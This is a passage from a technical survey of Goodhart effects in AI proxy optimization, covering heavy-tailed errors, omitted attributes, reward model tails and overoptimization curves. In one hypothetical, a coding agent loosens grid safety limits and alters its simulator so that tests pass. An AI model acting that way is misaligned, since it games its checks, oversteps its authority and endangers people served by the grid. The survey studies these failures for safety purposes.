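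A test on ordinary outcomes would reveal this kind of harm, because the correlation between U and V under the base policy also has the sign of a + c. In the example, it is −0.35. The proxy with noisy mediocre outcomes is harder to detect because its correlation with V is positive.

### Large errors on the worst outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example has a heavy-tailed error. V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its minimum is 0. With the scale of the error set to 1, an outcome with true utility v has an error above x with probability

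exp(−v(xᵖ − 1)), for x of at least 1.

For any fixed v above zero and p above 1, this tail is lighter than an exponential. But errors can be very large when v is close to zero, and averaging over all outcomes gives the power law Pr(X > x) = 1/xᵖ. Among outcomes with an error above x, the average V is also 1/xᵖ. With p = 3, the average V among outcomes with an error above 10 is 0.001.

As the threshold rises, almost all the outcomes that pass have extreme errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that the average V then falls towards 0 like 1/tᵖ. It falls faster when p is larger, meaning the tail is lighter.

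| Threshold t | Average V, error tail 1/x² | Average V, error tail 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |
| 30 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |

The lighter tail gives a higher average V at thresholds of 5 and 10, and a lower one only at higher thresholds. Comparing the tails at the same high threshold is misleading because a threshold of 30 is far more selective when the tail is lighter. The average V and the share of outcomes that pass both approach 1/tᵖ, so they end up about equal whatever p is. An agent that keeps the top one in 100,000 outcomes gets an average V of about 0.00001 with either tail.

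If V has no lower limit, the harm can be unlimited, even when the error is unbiased. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), Thomas and Kwa's follow-up to their forum post, describes such a case. Bad outcomes are equally likely to get a large positive or a large negative error, and the size of the error grows quickly as V falls. Suppose V is a standard normal variable and the error is plus or minus exp(V²/4) when V is below zero, and zero otherwise. Practically every outcome that passes a threshold of 100 then has V below −4.3.

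The variance of this error grows without limit as outcomes get worse. Thomas and Kwa left finding an example with bounded variance as an exercise, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed one. In their example, −V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so V is never positive. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of V, but its upper tail is heavier for worse outcomes. The tail follows a power law whose exponent falls from 4 at V = 0 towards 3 as V goes to minus infinity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that E[V | U > t] goes to minus infinity as t goes to infinity.

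This decline is extremely slow, because very bad outcomes are exponentially rare and their error tails are only slightly heavier. Balancing the two effects gives an average V of roughly −√(log t) at threshold t, so reaching −10 requires a threshold of about 10⁴³, which fewer than one outcome in 10¹³⁰ would pass. The theorem shows that an unbiased proxy with a fixed error variance can't guarantee a bound on the harm, but a realistic search would never come close to the limit where the harm becomes unbounded.

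El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a more practical case, a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The proxy estimated the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds but gave the user's original taste a weight of 50 instead of the correct 5. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The setting with the highest proxy score had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best setting had 56,539. The error comes from a single wrong parameter, so it depends on how each setting affects the user and isn't independent noise.

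In a discussion they call speculative, they suggest that large overestimates may often go with bad outcomes, because X = U − V. If the proxy's scores stay within a narrow range but true utility can be extremely low, the largest errors occur where V is lowest. Such an error does harm only if the outcome's score is high. An outcome with V = −1,000 and a score of −5 has an error of 995, but an agent looking for high scores would still reject it.

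### Four results of hard selection

Majka and El-Mhamdi classify proxies by what happens as the threshold rises towards the highest possible score:

- **No Goodhart.** The average V approaches its maximum, and the correlation between U and V stays positive among the outcomes kept.
- **Benign Goodhart.** The average V approaches its maximum, but the correlation goes to zero.
- **Weak Goodhart.** The average V stays below some level that is lower than its maximum.
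- **Strong Goodhart.** The average V approaches its minimum.

The maximum or minimum can be infinite. The categories overlap, since a correlation can stay positive while going to zero, and every strong case also meets the definition of a weak one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" for any negative correlation among the top scores. A bounded V with an independent power-law error is strong in that sense but only weak under the newer definition, because the average V returns to the base policy's average instead of falling to V's minimum.

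| V and X | Limit of the average V | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and normal | +∞ | Benign |
| Independent, error with a much heavier tail | Base policy's average | Weak |
| Noise only where V is between −1 and 1 | 1 | Weak |
| Jointly normal, slope −0.25 | −∞ | Strong |
| Exponential V, largest errors near V = 0 | 0, the minimum | Strong |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang's unbiased error | −∞ | Strong |

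The categories describe only the limit, so they group the jointly normal case with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, even though harm is already noticeable in the top 1% of scores in the jointly normal case and only at astronomically high thresholds in their example.

### Whether dependence is the likelier cause of harm

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that independent noise is the wrong model of the problem. People choose a proxy because it works in familiar situations, but in other situations it may be unrelated or even opposed to true utility. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifeless copies of them. A human judge who assesses ordinary research proposals well may still fail on one designed to manipulate the judge. Another reader thought dependence between the error and the true value was much more likely to cause a catastrophe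 than independent, heavy-tailed noise.

The authors largely agreed. One replied that failures in unfamiliar situations are probably more important overall, but that other researchers had already modeled them, including cases where a proxy leaves out things people value and the agent sacrifices those things to raise its score. Thomas and Kwa wanted to show that optimization can fail even without such a conflict. They could not find a simple assumption about dependence that would produce unlimited harm. The author who replied also warned against taking comfort in the result that independent error never leaves an agent below its starting average, because a random action by a highly capable system might itself be a disaster.

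Some experimental evidence also suggests that the error depends on the true value. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. If the error were independent, true utility should then keep rising, but Gao and colleagues had seen the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains the difference, because outputs with large errors may have features that people dislike. They also mention other explanations, such as heavy tails that their search missed or heavier-tailed errors in Gao and colleagues' reward models. They suggest designing reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences.

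A fall in true value below the base policy's level is better evidence that the error depends on the true value, because independent error can't cause such a fall under threshold selection, best-of-n or exact optimization with a KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues observed this fall in all five of their environments when they trained without a penalty. Their training method doesn't exactly match any of these procedures, so the comparison doesn't rule out other causes.

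*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for complex human preferences leaves many things unconstrained and the error can grow along any of them. It acknowledges that the theorems it relies on cover only specific families of distributions. Those theorems show that severe harm is possible, but not how often the errors of real proxies are largest on the worst outcomes.

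## Missing attributes, wrong trade-offs and too little information

If a proxy leaves out something people value, its errors tend to be largest where that thing is scarcest. Suppose true utility is the sum of two attributes, V = x + y, and the proxy counts only the first, U = x. The error is X = −y. An agent that gives up y to get more x moves toward the outcomes the proxy overrates most.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of this problem. A state of the world is a list of attributes, and V rises with each of them. A cost function also rises with each attribute, so limited resources restrict which states are feasible. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The proxy rises with every attribute it includes but omits at least one. The agent moves the world through feasible states towards the highest possible proxy score.

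If the path settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest value there. If one were higher, the agent could raise the score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an included attribute.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. A happiness level of x costs 2ˣ and a beauty level of y costs 2ʸ, so each further point doubles the cost of that attribute. The total budget is 20, and neither attribute can fall below 0. The agent starts with 3 points of each, which cost 16 together, and maximizes happiness alone.

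| Stage | Happiness x | Beauty y | True utility V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Rest of the budget spent | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| One point of beauty given up | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Two points given up | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| No beauty left | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The first point of beauty yields 0.42 points of happiness, and the last yields only 0.08. The best feasible state has 3.32 points of each attribute and a true utility of 6.64, so the regret is 2.40. The error −y ranges from −4.25 to 0, so the bound on regret based on its spread is 4.25.

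### When the agent ends below its starting point

If the agent starts with 2 points of each attribute, it reaches the same final state, but V rises from 4 to 4.25. Omitting beauty still causes regret, though the agent improves on the starting point because beauty can't fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −10, V would end at about −5.7 from either start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns this lower limit. Its compactness condition requires that, for every level u, the feasible states with V of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough up or down makes the state either infeasible or worse than u. The theorem shows that this condition is equivalent to a guarantee of harm: for every level u, every proxy that omits at least one attribute and every omitted attribute, optimizing the proxy leaves V at or below u if that attribute's lowest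 possible value is low enough.

The proof that the condition implies harm starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those with V of at least u, which exists by compactness. From this state, the agent can raise the score further by lowering the omitted attribute and raising an included one. Every state with V of at least u therefore has a proxy score below the highest possible one, so an agent that approaches the highest score must eventually let V fall below u.

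Leaving an attribute out of the proxy can be harmless when the condition fails. Suppose the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is V = x + 2y and the proxy is y. Giving up one point of x for one point of y lowers V by one and raises it by two, so the agent does well by giving up x completely.

Whether a trade helps depends on each attribute's sensitivity, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define as its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost. In the happiness example, both attributes have the same marginal utility, but the marginal cost of happiness rises as happiness grows, so its sensitivity falls. They proved that compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity never increases and falls to zero as the attribute grows. The proof also assumes that V and the cost are sums of separate terms and that no marginal cost gets arbitrarily close to zero.

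Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only for sufficiently low limits, and the actual limits may be higher, as in the example that starts from 2 and 2. The condition also excludes any V that is bounded below, which makes it too strong. If V can't fall below some level, the set of states at or above that level includes every feasible state and extends downward without limit, so this set isn't compact. Squeezing V into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function would therefore break the condition without changing which states are better.

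Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Under this condition, an agent that settles at a proxy optimum ends with less true utility than it started with. In the happiness example, the condition holds when the agent starts at 3 and 3 but fails when it starts at 2 and 2. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best feasible states keep some omitted attribute above its minimum. Minimal Balance guarantees positive regret, but the agent may still end better off than it started.

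Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the agent is already known to drive omitted attributes to their minimum. But a designer can use it to ask concretely whether any feasible gain could make up for losing all of a given attribute. Neither Neth's conditions nor the compactness theorem shows how soon V starts to fall.

### Holding attributes constant and revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its true utility, V, is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can total at most 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, so V is 16. If the proxy includes only revenue and quality, the agent ends with 7.07 of each and none of the other two, and V falls to 14.1. On the way, it may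 pass through the best state, which has 5 of each attribute and a V of 20.

They present this as meeting their theorem's conditions, but it doesn't quite fit. The model requires the cost to rise with every attribute, but when the attributes are squared, moving one from 0 to −1 uses resources instead of freeing them. The agent therefore has no reason to push diversity or well-being below zero, and V ends at 14.1 however low their limits are.

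The first remedy is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute constant. The designer can then use V as the proxy, with the omitted attributes fixed at their current values, and the proxy equals V in every state the agent is allowed to enter. In the happiness example, V rises from 6 to 6.58 and stays there. However, it is difficult to make an agent leave a large set of unlisted attributes unchanged.

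The second remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. Revision alone guarantees nothing, because an agent could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one before the next revision. In that worst case, the designer can do no better than switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which gives up an omitted attribute only to put the freed resources into included ones. If the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, a small enough rise in its score also raises V. The designer can repeat this step as long as some included attributes are more sensitive than the omitted ones and the agent changes the world slowly between revisions.

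Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others constant. In the recommender example, the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. The agent first trades diversity for revenue until both are at 5, which raises V from 16 to 18. It then does the same with well-being and quality, which raises V to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this procedure converges to the best state if V is concave and the cost is convex.

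Neth replies that a designer who can measure every attribute and its sensitivity has little need for a proxy. The combined remedy also requires the agent to keep some attributes constant that may be impossible to measure. However, it requires less than a full description of V, because the designer needs the sensitivities only in the states the agent visits.

### Every attribute included, with the wrong weights

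A proxy can also be simpler than true utility without omitting any attributes. In Neth's example, a person values αx + βy but doesn't know the weights α and β, so they use x + y as the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't cover this case.

Cross and colleagues study wrong trade-offs in their third framework. A tradeoff proxy is any continuous function that rises with every attribute the true utility function V depends on. It can differ from V only in how it trades one attribute against another. The feasible combinations of attributes form a bounded set.

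The result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible points from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. (The frontier includes points that the agent can approach but not reach.) An agent that maximizes a tradeoff proxy always ends on the frontier, because anywhere else it could raise the proxy score by improving one attribute without lowering the others. Its loss is therefore at most the difference in true value between the best and worst points on the frontier.

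Cross and colleagues proved that no smaller bound holds for all tradeoff proxies. Their Theorem 6.1 states that a tradeoff proxy can drive true utility to η or below exactly when some point on the frontier has V of at most η. To construct such a proxy, they give it a contour line that bends almost into a right angle at that point. No feasible point has more of one attribute than this point without having less of another, so a contour bent sharply enough touches the feasible set only at its corner, and every other feasible point gets a lower proxy score.

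One example is an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. It has accurate data on the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and its objective increases with both. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but lower satisfaction. By the theorem, at least one objective that increases with both is highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

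In the happiness example, V is 4.25 at the two worst points on the frontier, one with no beauty and the other with no happiness. A proxy that ignores beauty also leads to the point with no beauty. Including every attribute therefore doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee here unless the designer also knows something about the weights. The table shows what happens if the proxy is x + wy when the correct w is 1.

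| Weight on beauty w | Happiness x | Beauty y | True utility V | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 0.17 |
| 1/4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 0.64 |
| 1/10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 | 1.60 |
| 1/19 or less | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 2.40 |

A weight that is wrong by a factor of two costs little here because the frontier is curved. A rough idea of the weights helps on any feasible set if V and U are weighted sums of attributes that can't be negative. Suppose each weight in the proxy is at most the correct one and at least 1/k of it. Then

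V(chosen) ≥ U(chosen) ≥ U(best) ≥ V(best)/k,

so the agent gets at least 1/k of the best possible true utility.

The shape of the feasible set can make the weights irrelevant. If the attributes don't compete for resources, the agent can maximize all of them at once. The frontier is then a single point, and optimizing any tradeoff proxy reaches it.

At the other extreme, a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state. Corollary 6.1 gives the condition for this to happen with some choice of V and U. Some feasible point must be incomparable with all the others, meaning that each of them is better in one attribute and worse in another. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a tilted rhombus and describe such regions as possible but not very natural. However, a fixed budget that must be spent in full also meets the condition. Suppose an agent must divide exactly ten hours between tasks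 a and b, with V = 2a + b and U = a + 2b. To maximize U, it spends all ten hours on b. V is then 10, its lowest possible value, while the highest is 20. If the agent could waste time, the lowest possible V would be 0, so this choice would no longer be the worst.

### How much information a safe proxy must contain

Correcting a proxy's attributes and weights takes information about what people value. Marklund and colleagues ask how much of this information a proxy must contain before it is safe to have an agent maximize it exactly. In their model, the designer must choose the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about.

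Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy depends on neither the environment nor the true utility. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. An uninformed objective also contains no information about the true utility, but the agent pursues it with full knowledge of the environment. A highly capable robot that maximizes the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world in a way nobody wants. The paper defines a catastrophe as an average V below some safety threshold between the values of these two baselines.

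In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its proxy rewards fewer outages and more passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. Together, these changes create a serious risk of a blackout. The designer could fix each loophole after finding it, but there are too many to list in advance.

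The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and let s be the safety threshold. Let q be the average V from optimizing the best uninformed objective, plus half the standard deviation of V under that objective. Theorem 1 states that if the average V is at least s, the proxy contains at least

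(1/a) · [ s · log(s/q) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − q)) ]

bits of information about V, with logarithms to base 2. The bracket is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and q. Any message of fixed length from which the agent constructs the proxy must be at least this long.

Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case first. Each outcome is safe, with V = 1, with probability q, and otherwise has V = 0. Each outcome is also attainable with probability a. Safe policies are more common than safe outcomes, so a random policy does better than optimizing a random objective. The proof has four steps:

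1. Give each outcome a random label from 1 to 1/a, and then draw one label at random. Only outcomes with that label are attainable. This gives each outcome the right chance of being attainable, and the designer doesn't know which label will be drawn.
2. For each label, the proxy determines which outcome the agent would choose. Without information about V, that choice would be safe with probability q. Raising the probability to s takes at least as many bits as the expression in brackets.
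3. Outcomes with different labels have independent true utilities, so information about one label is no help with another. The numbers of bits for the 1/a labels add up.
4. The proxy may do better on some labels than on others. But the divergence is convex, so this can't reduce the total below 1/a times the divergence at the average.

For example, suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the agent must choose a safe outcome 90% of the time, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The bracket is 0.9 · log 900 + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.999), or 8.5 bits, so the proxy must contain at least 8.5 million bits about V, about a megabyte. If the designer provides this information through comparisons between pairs of outcomes chosen without regard to V, each answer gives at most one bit. The designer therefore needs at least 8.5 million answers.

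| Share of outcomes that are safe | Attainability | Bits needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | One in a thousand | 8,500 |
| One in a thousand | One in a million | 8.5 million |
| One in a thousand | One in a billion | 8.5 billion |
| One in a million | One in a billion | 17.5 billion |

The information required only about doubles when safe outcomes become a thousand times rarer, but it grows a thousandfold when outcomes become a thousand times less attainable, because the designer in effect needs a plan with a safe choice for each of 1/a situations. If the designer could wait to see which outcomes were attainable, 8.5 bits might be enough, so Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy while the agent is working. They also prove that a weaker optimizer can do better than an uninformed policy even with very little information.

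For the coding agent, they estimate that describing one outcome (a full record of future prompts, data and logs) might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket in the theorem depends on the information needed to find some safe outcome, not to describe a particular one. If one record in a thousand is safe, finding a safe one takes about 10 bits. It would take terabytes only if about one record in 2 to the power of several trillion were safe.

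### When similar outcomes have similar value

The factor 1/a relies on the assumption that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the others. Real preferences have patterns, so people who object to one blackout will probably object to a similar one an hour later. In an extreme case that the assumption rules out, the agent already knows that V is one of a million candidate functions, and the designer can identify V exactly with 20 bits, however hard the outcomes are to attain.

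Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that the agent knows in advance. V is the same throughout each group and independent between groups. The bound has the same form, but a is now the attainability of the most attainable group, meaning the agent's best chance of bringing about at least one of its outcomes. A group is at least as attainable as each of its members, so grouping cannot raise the bound. If some group has an attainability of one half, the requirement in the example drops from 8.5 million bits to 17 bits.

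Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping is unlikely to help this much. They suppose that the environment has no randomness and that the agent can bring about either any outcome in a group or none of them. The group is then no more attainable than a single outcome, and the bound stays as large as before.

This supposition fails when outcomes differ in details the agent can't control. Two records of the same well-run grid might differ only in the millisecond at which a customer switched on a kettle. The environment determines that, so at most one of the records is attainable. With a million equally likely variants, each has an attainability of at most one in a million, but the agent may be certain to bring about one of them. Grouping the variants could then reduce the requirement from 8.5 million bits to 8.5 bits.

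Other differences can't be removed by grouping like this. A cheap new power source, for example, would change which broad kinds of outcome the agent can bring about, and people may judge those kinds very differently. How much information a safe proxy needs therefore depends on how many such situations the designer must provide for in advance, and Marklund and colleagues don't estimate that number.

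## Testing a real proxy: tails, calibration and overoptimization curves

A designer can estimate how heavy a proxy's tail is by sampling outputs from the base policy and scoring them with the proxy. To learn about the proxy's error, the designer also needs the true utility of at least some outputs, which is much harder to obtain.

### Reading the tail of the scores

To make a quantile plot, the tester sorts the scores and plots each one against a reference distribution's value at the same rank. The points lie on a straight line if the scores' distribution has the same shape as the reference. If the reference is exponential, a heavy upper tail makes the curve steepen and a normal tail makes it flatten.

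The Hill estimator measures the exponent of a power law. It takes the k highest scores x₁ to xₖ and compares them with the next one, xₖ₊₁:

(1/k) · Σ log( xᵢ / xₖ₊₁ ).

If the tail falls like 1/xᵃ, the estimate approaches 1/a, with a relative standard error of about 1/√k. Testers plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a level stretch, which suggests a power law. With unlimited data, the estimates would be:

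| Scores used | Power law 1/x³ | Standard normal | Power law 1/x³, plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Top 1% | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Adding 10 to every power-law value doesn't change how heavy the tail is, but it lowers the Hill estimate so much that it matches the estimate for the normal values in the top 1%. Reward models have no natural zero, so a single Hill estimate is weak evidence of how heavy their tails are. The trend across rows is more informative.

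Even the exact distribution of proxy scores is weak evidence about the error X = U − V. If true utility V is standard normal, the proxies U = V and U = −V have identical score distributions, although the first has no error and the second ranks all outcomes in reverse. A heavy-tailed proxy may reflect heavy-tailed true utility, as with financial returns, rather than heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed proxy suggests a light-tailed error, because V and X could both be heavy-tailed only if their extremes cancelled. They consider such cancellation unusual, but it happens whenever scores stay within a narrow range while true utility can be extremely low.

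Tasks with right and wrong answers allow a more direct check, because all wrong answers have the same true utility and their scores differ only because of error. *Whether or Where?* recommends plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each level. If the error is independent of correctness, the slope of this plot shows which tail theorem applies. The slope keeps steepening for normal error, settles at a constant for exponential error and flattens towards zero for heavy-tailed error.

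### Measurements of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts did too, and their Hill plot never levelled off. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's and included an outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the chatbot's texts because a chatbot is a more realistic base policy than one that generates random tokens.

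They also searched for inputs that Starling scores extremely high or low. A policy that produced the highest-scoring input they found 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, with a divergence of about 13 nats. In catastrophic Goodhart, by contrast, a huge gain in score requires almost no divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, so it can't rule out that extreme scores exist.

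Newer measurements also describe proxy scores rather than errors. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2 gave to a small model's work on competition mathematics. In nine randomly chosen cases, the top 20% of scores fitted a normal curve, although the rest were skewed or had several peaks. *BEACON* (2025) found that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normal overall but were skewed or had outliers for some prompts. Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so the distribution for each prompt is the one that matters.

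Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tail for each of 500 prompts from 1,024 answers and found that the tails varied widely. They call a prompt "heavy-tailed" when many answers score near the maximum of a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on this scale are bounded, so their tails are light in the sense used in the theorems on catastrophic Goodhart.

Hsu and colleagues' selection method adapts to the estimate. It weights answers almost exponentially by score when few score near the maximum, as a KL penalty does, and closer to linearly when many do, as a chi-squared penalty does. On mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, best-of-n's true reward eventually fell as n grew, while the adaptive method avoided the fall and reached higher true rewards than linear weighting. The estimate uses only about √n of the scores, so with 50 answers it uses seven and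 has a relative standard error of nearly 40%. They warn that the method may be unreliable with fewer than 50 answers.

Estimates can mislead even with far more data. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied toxicity scores for text from four language models, with 30,000 prompts each. Zhou estimated a tail index that is 1/a for a power law, zero for a normal or exponential tail, and negative for a tail with a hard upper limit. When the scores were probabilities, the index in the top 5% was between 0.91 and 1.21, which would mean an extremely heavy tail even though the scores can't exceed 1. After Zhou replaced each probability p with log(p/(1 − p)), the index in the top 1% was between −0.18 and 0.

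Most of the probabilities were tiny, which is a likelier cause of the high values than the upper limit of 1 that Zhou blames. For small p the conversion is nearly a logarithm, which turns a power-law tail into an exponential one. The conversion also preserves the order of the scores, so it can't affect which output best-of-n picks. The shape of the proxy's tail alone therefore can't determine whether best-of-n will fail.

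Small samples caused another false alarm. Disturbing one model's inputs appeared to raise its tail index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.01 with 30,000. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 requires at least 1,570 scores above the threshold in each group, or about 31,400 outputs per group if the threshold is set at the top 5%.

### How good the highest-scoring outputs are

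A tester who can judge true utility can skip the tail and look directly at the outputs that optimization favors. Let Q(u) be the average true utility of outputs at quantile u of the proxy score, so that Q(0.99) describes outputs that outscore 99% of the others for the same prompt. The average true utility under best-of-n is then

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, the weight moves towards u = 1. At n = 64, nearly half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores. *Whether or Where?* proves that true utility can fall as n increases only if Q falls somewhere, and that the curve of true utility against n has no more turning points than Q. If the proxy is wrong only in the top share δ of scores, the effect stays small until n approaches 1/δ.

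The paper's audit compares the average true utility of the highest-scoring outputs with the average over all outputs. A negative difference, called negative tail excess, means that the top outputs are worse than a random pick. The researchers applied the audit to public data on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt and 13 reward models. Of the 65 combinations, six had negative tail excess among the top four answers, and all six were on a set of programming problems. The share of correct programs fell clearly for these four:

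| Reward model | Best n | Fall in share correct from there to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 0.059 |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 0.076 |

To check whether the audit predicts failures, the researchers used half of the prompts to estimate tail excess and choose a limit on n, then tested the limit on the other half. Swapping the halves gave 130 tests. The limit clearly helped in nine, eight of them on the programming problems. The researchers measured how well tail excess identified those nine by its AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random one of the nine above a random one of the other tests. The AUC was 0.983 for tail excess and 0.972 for ordinary ranking accuracy, too close to show which predictor is better. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores had an AUC of 0.355, worse than chance.

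The way a reward model receives its input can also cause a failure. On competition mathematics, the share of correct answers showed no clear decline when the Tulu-3 reward model received both the question and the answer. When it received only the answer, the share fell by 0.06 between n = 4 and n = 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual chat format removed the clear decline, so the missing question alone doesn't explain it.

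An audit covers only the range it samples. In the earlier example with one terrible outcome in 10,000, the tail excess in the top eighth of scores is +0.44, yet best-of-n ends with a true utility of 0.

The curve Q also matters under a KL penalty. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that true utility and proxy score are both spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each true value has exactly one score. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and the best policy weights Q(u) in proportion to exp(u/β). The table applies the paper's formula to three proxies.

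| Proxy | Average V at 2.0 nats | At 2.9 nats | At 4.3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct everywhere | 0.950 | 0.980 | 0.995 |
| Top tenth correct, the rest reversed | 0.842 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Top tenth reversed, the rest correct | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.905 |

With enough optimization, a proxy that ranks only the best tenth of outputs correctly does almost as well as a perfect one. If the proxy instead reverses the order within that tenth, true utility declines but never falls below 0.9. Severe harm can occur only if the proxy gives its highest scores to outputs with low true utility.

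The paper also tested whether judging the best answers more accurately improves training. GPT-4.1 wrote grading criteria for each prompt, then refined them by comparing pairs of answers from stronger models. On medical questions, a model trained with the initial criteria beat a reference model 22% of the time. Refining the criteria with one pair of good answers barely changed this, while one pair of excellent answers raised it to 27% and four varied pairs of excellent answers raised it to 34%. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons with the reference model, but scores on a separate medical benchmark rose too, from 0.30 to 0.35.

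### Errors that training ignores or benefits from

Policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning repeatedly sample outputs and make those that score above the current average more likely, rather than selecting the highest-scoring output directly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses a simplified model of this process to sort errors by their effect on true reward.

An error is usually harmless if the wrongly scored output still scores below the starting policy's average, because such outputs seldom gain probability. The exception is when that output is actually the best one. Errors on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces also have little effect, because these outputs contribute little to each training step. However, the proof covers only a limited training time, and it requires the starting probability of these outputs to be exponentially smaller as that time grows. Best-of-n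 sampling gives no such protection once n is large enough for these outputs to appear among the samples.

Some proxy errors help training. In one experiment, the best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre but more common one had 0.8, and all others had −1. A policy trained on the true reward moved towards the mediocre output and stalled there. A policy trained on a proxy that gave the mediocre output −1 went straight to the best one.

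The researchers used this classification to modify ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model. Their version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the inferior output scores below the policy's average for that prompt. They then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the gold standard. The new measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Neither measure can therefore replace tracking true reward during training.

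### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues tracked it in 2022 with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion. Most of the proxies learned from 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

Best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·log d).

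Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times its peak's KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several on their data, but they also tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They proposed it after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

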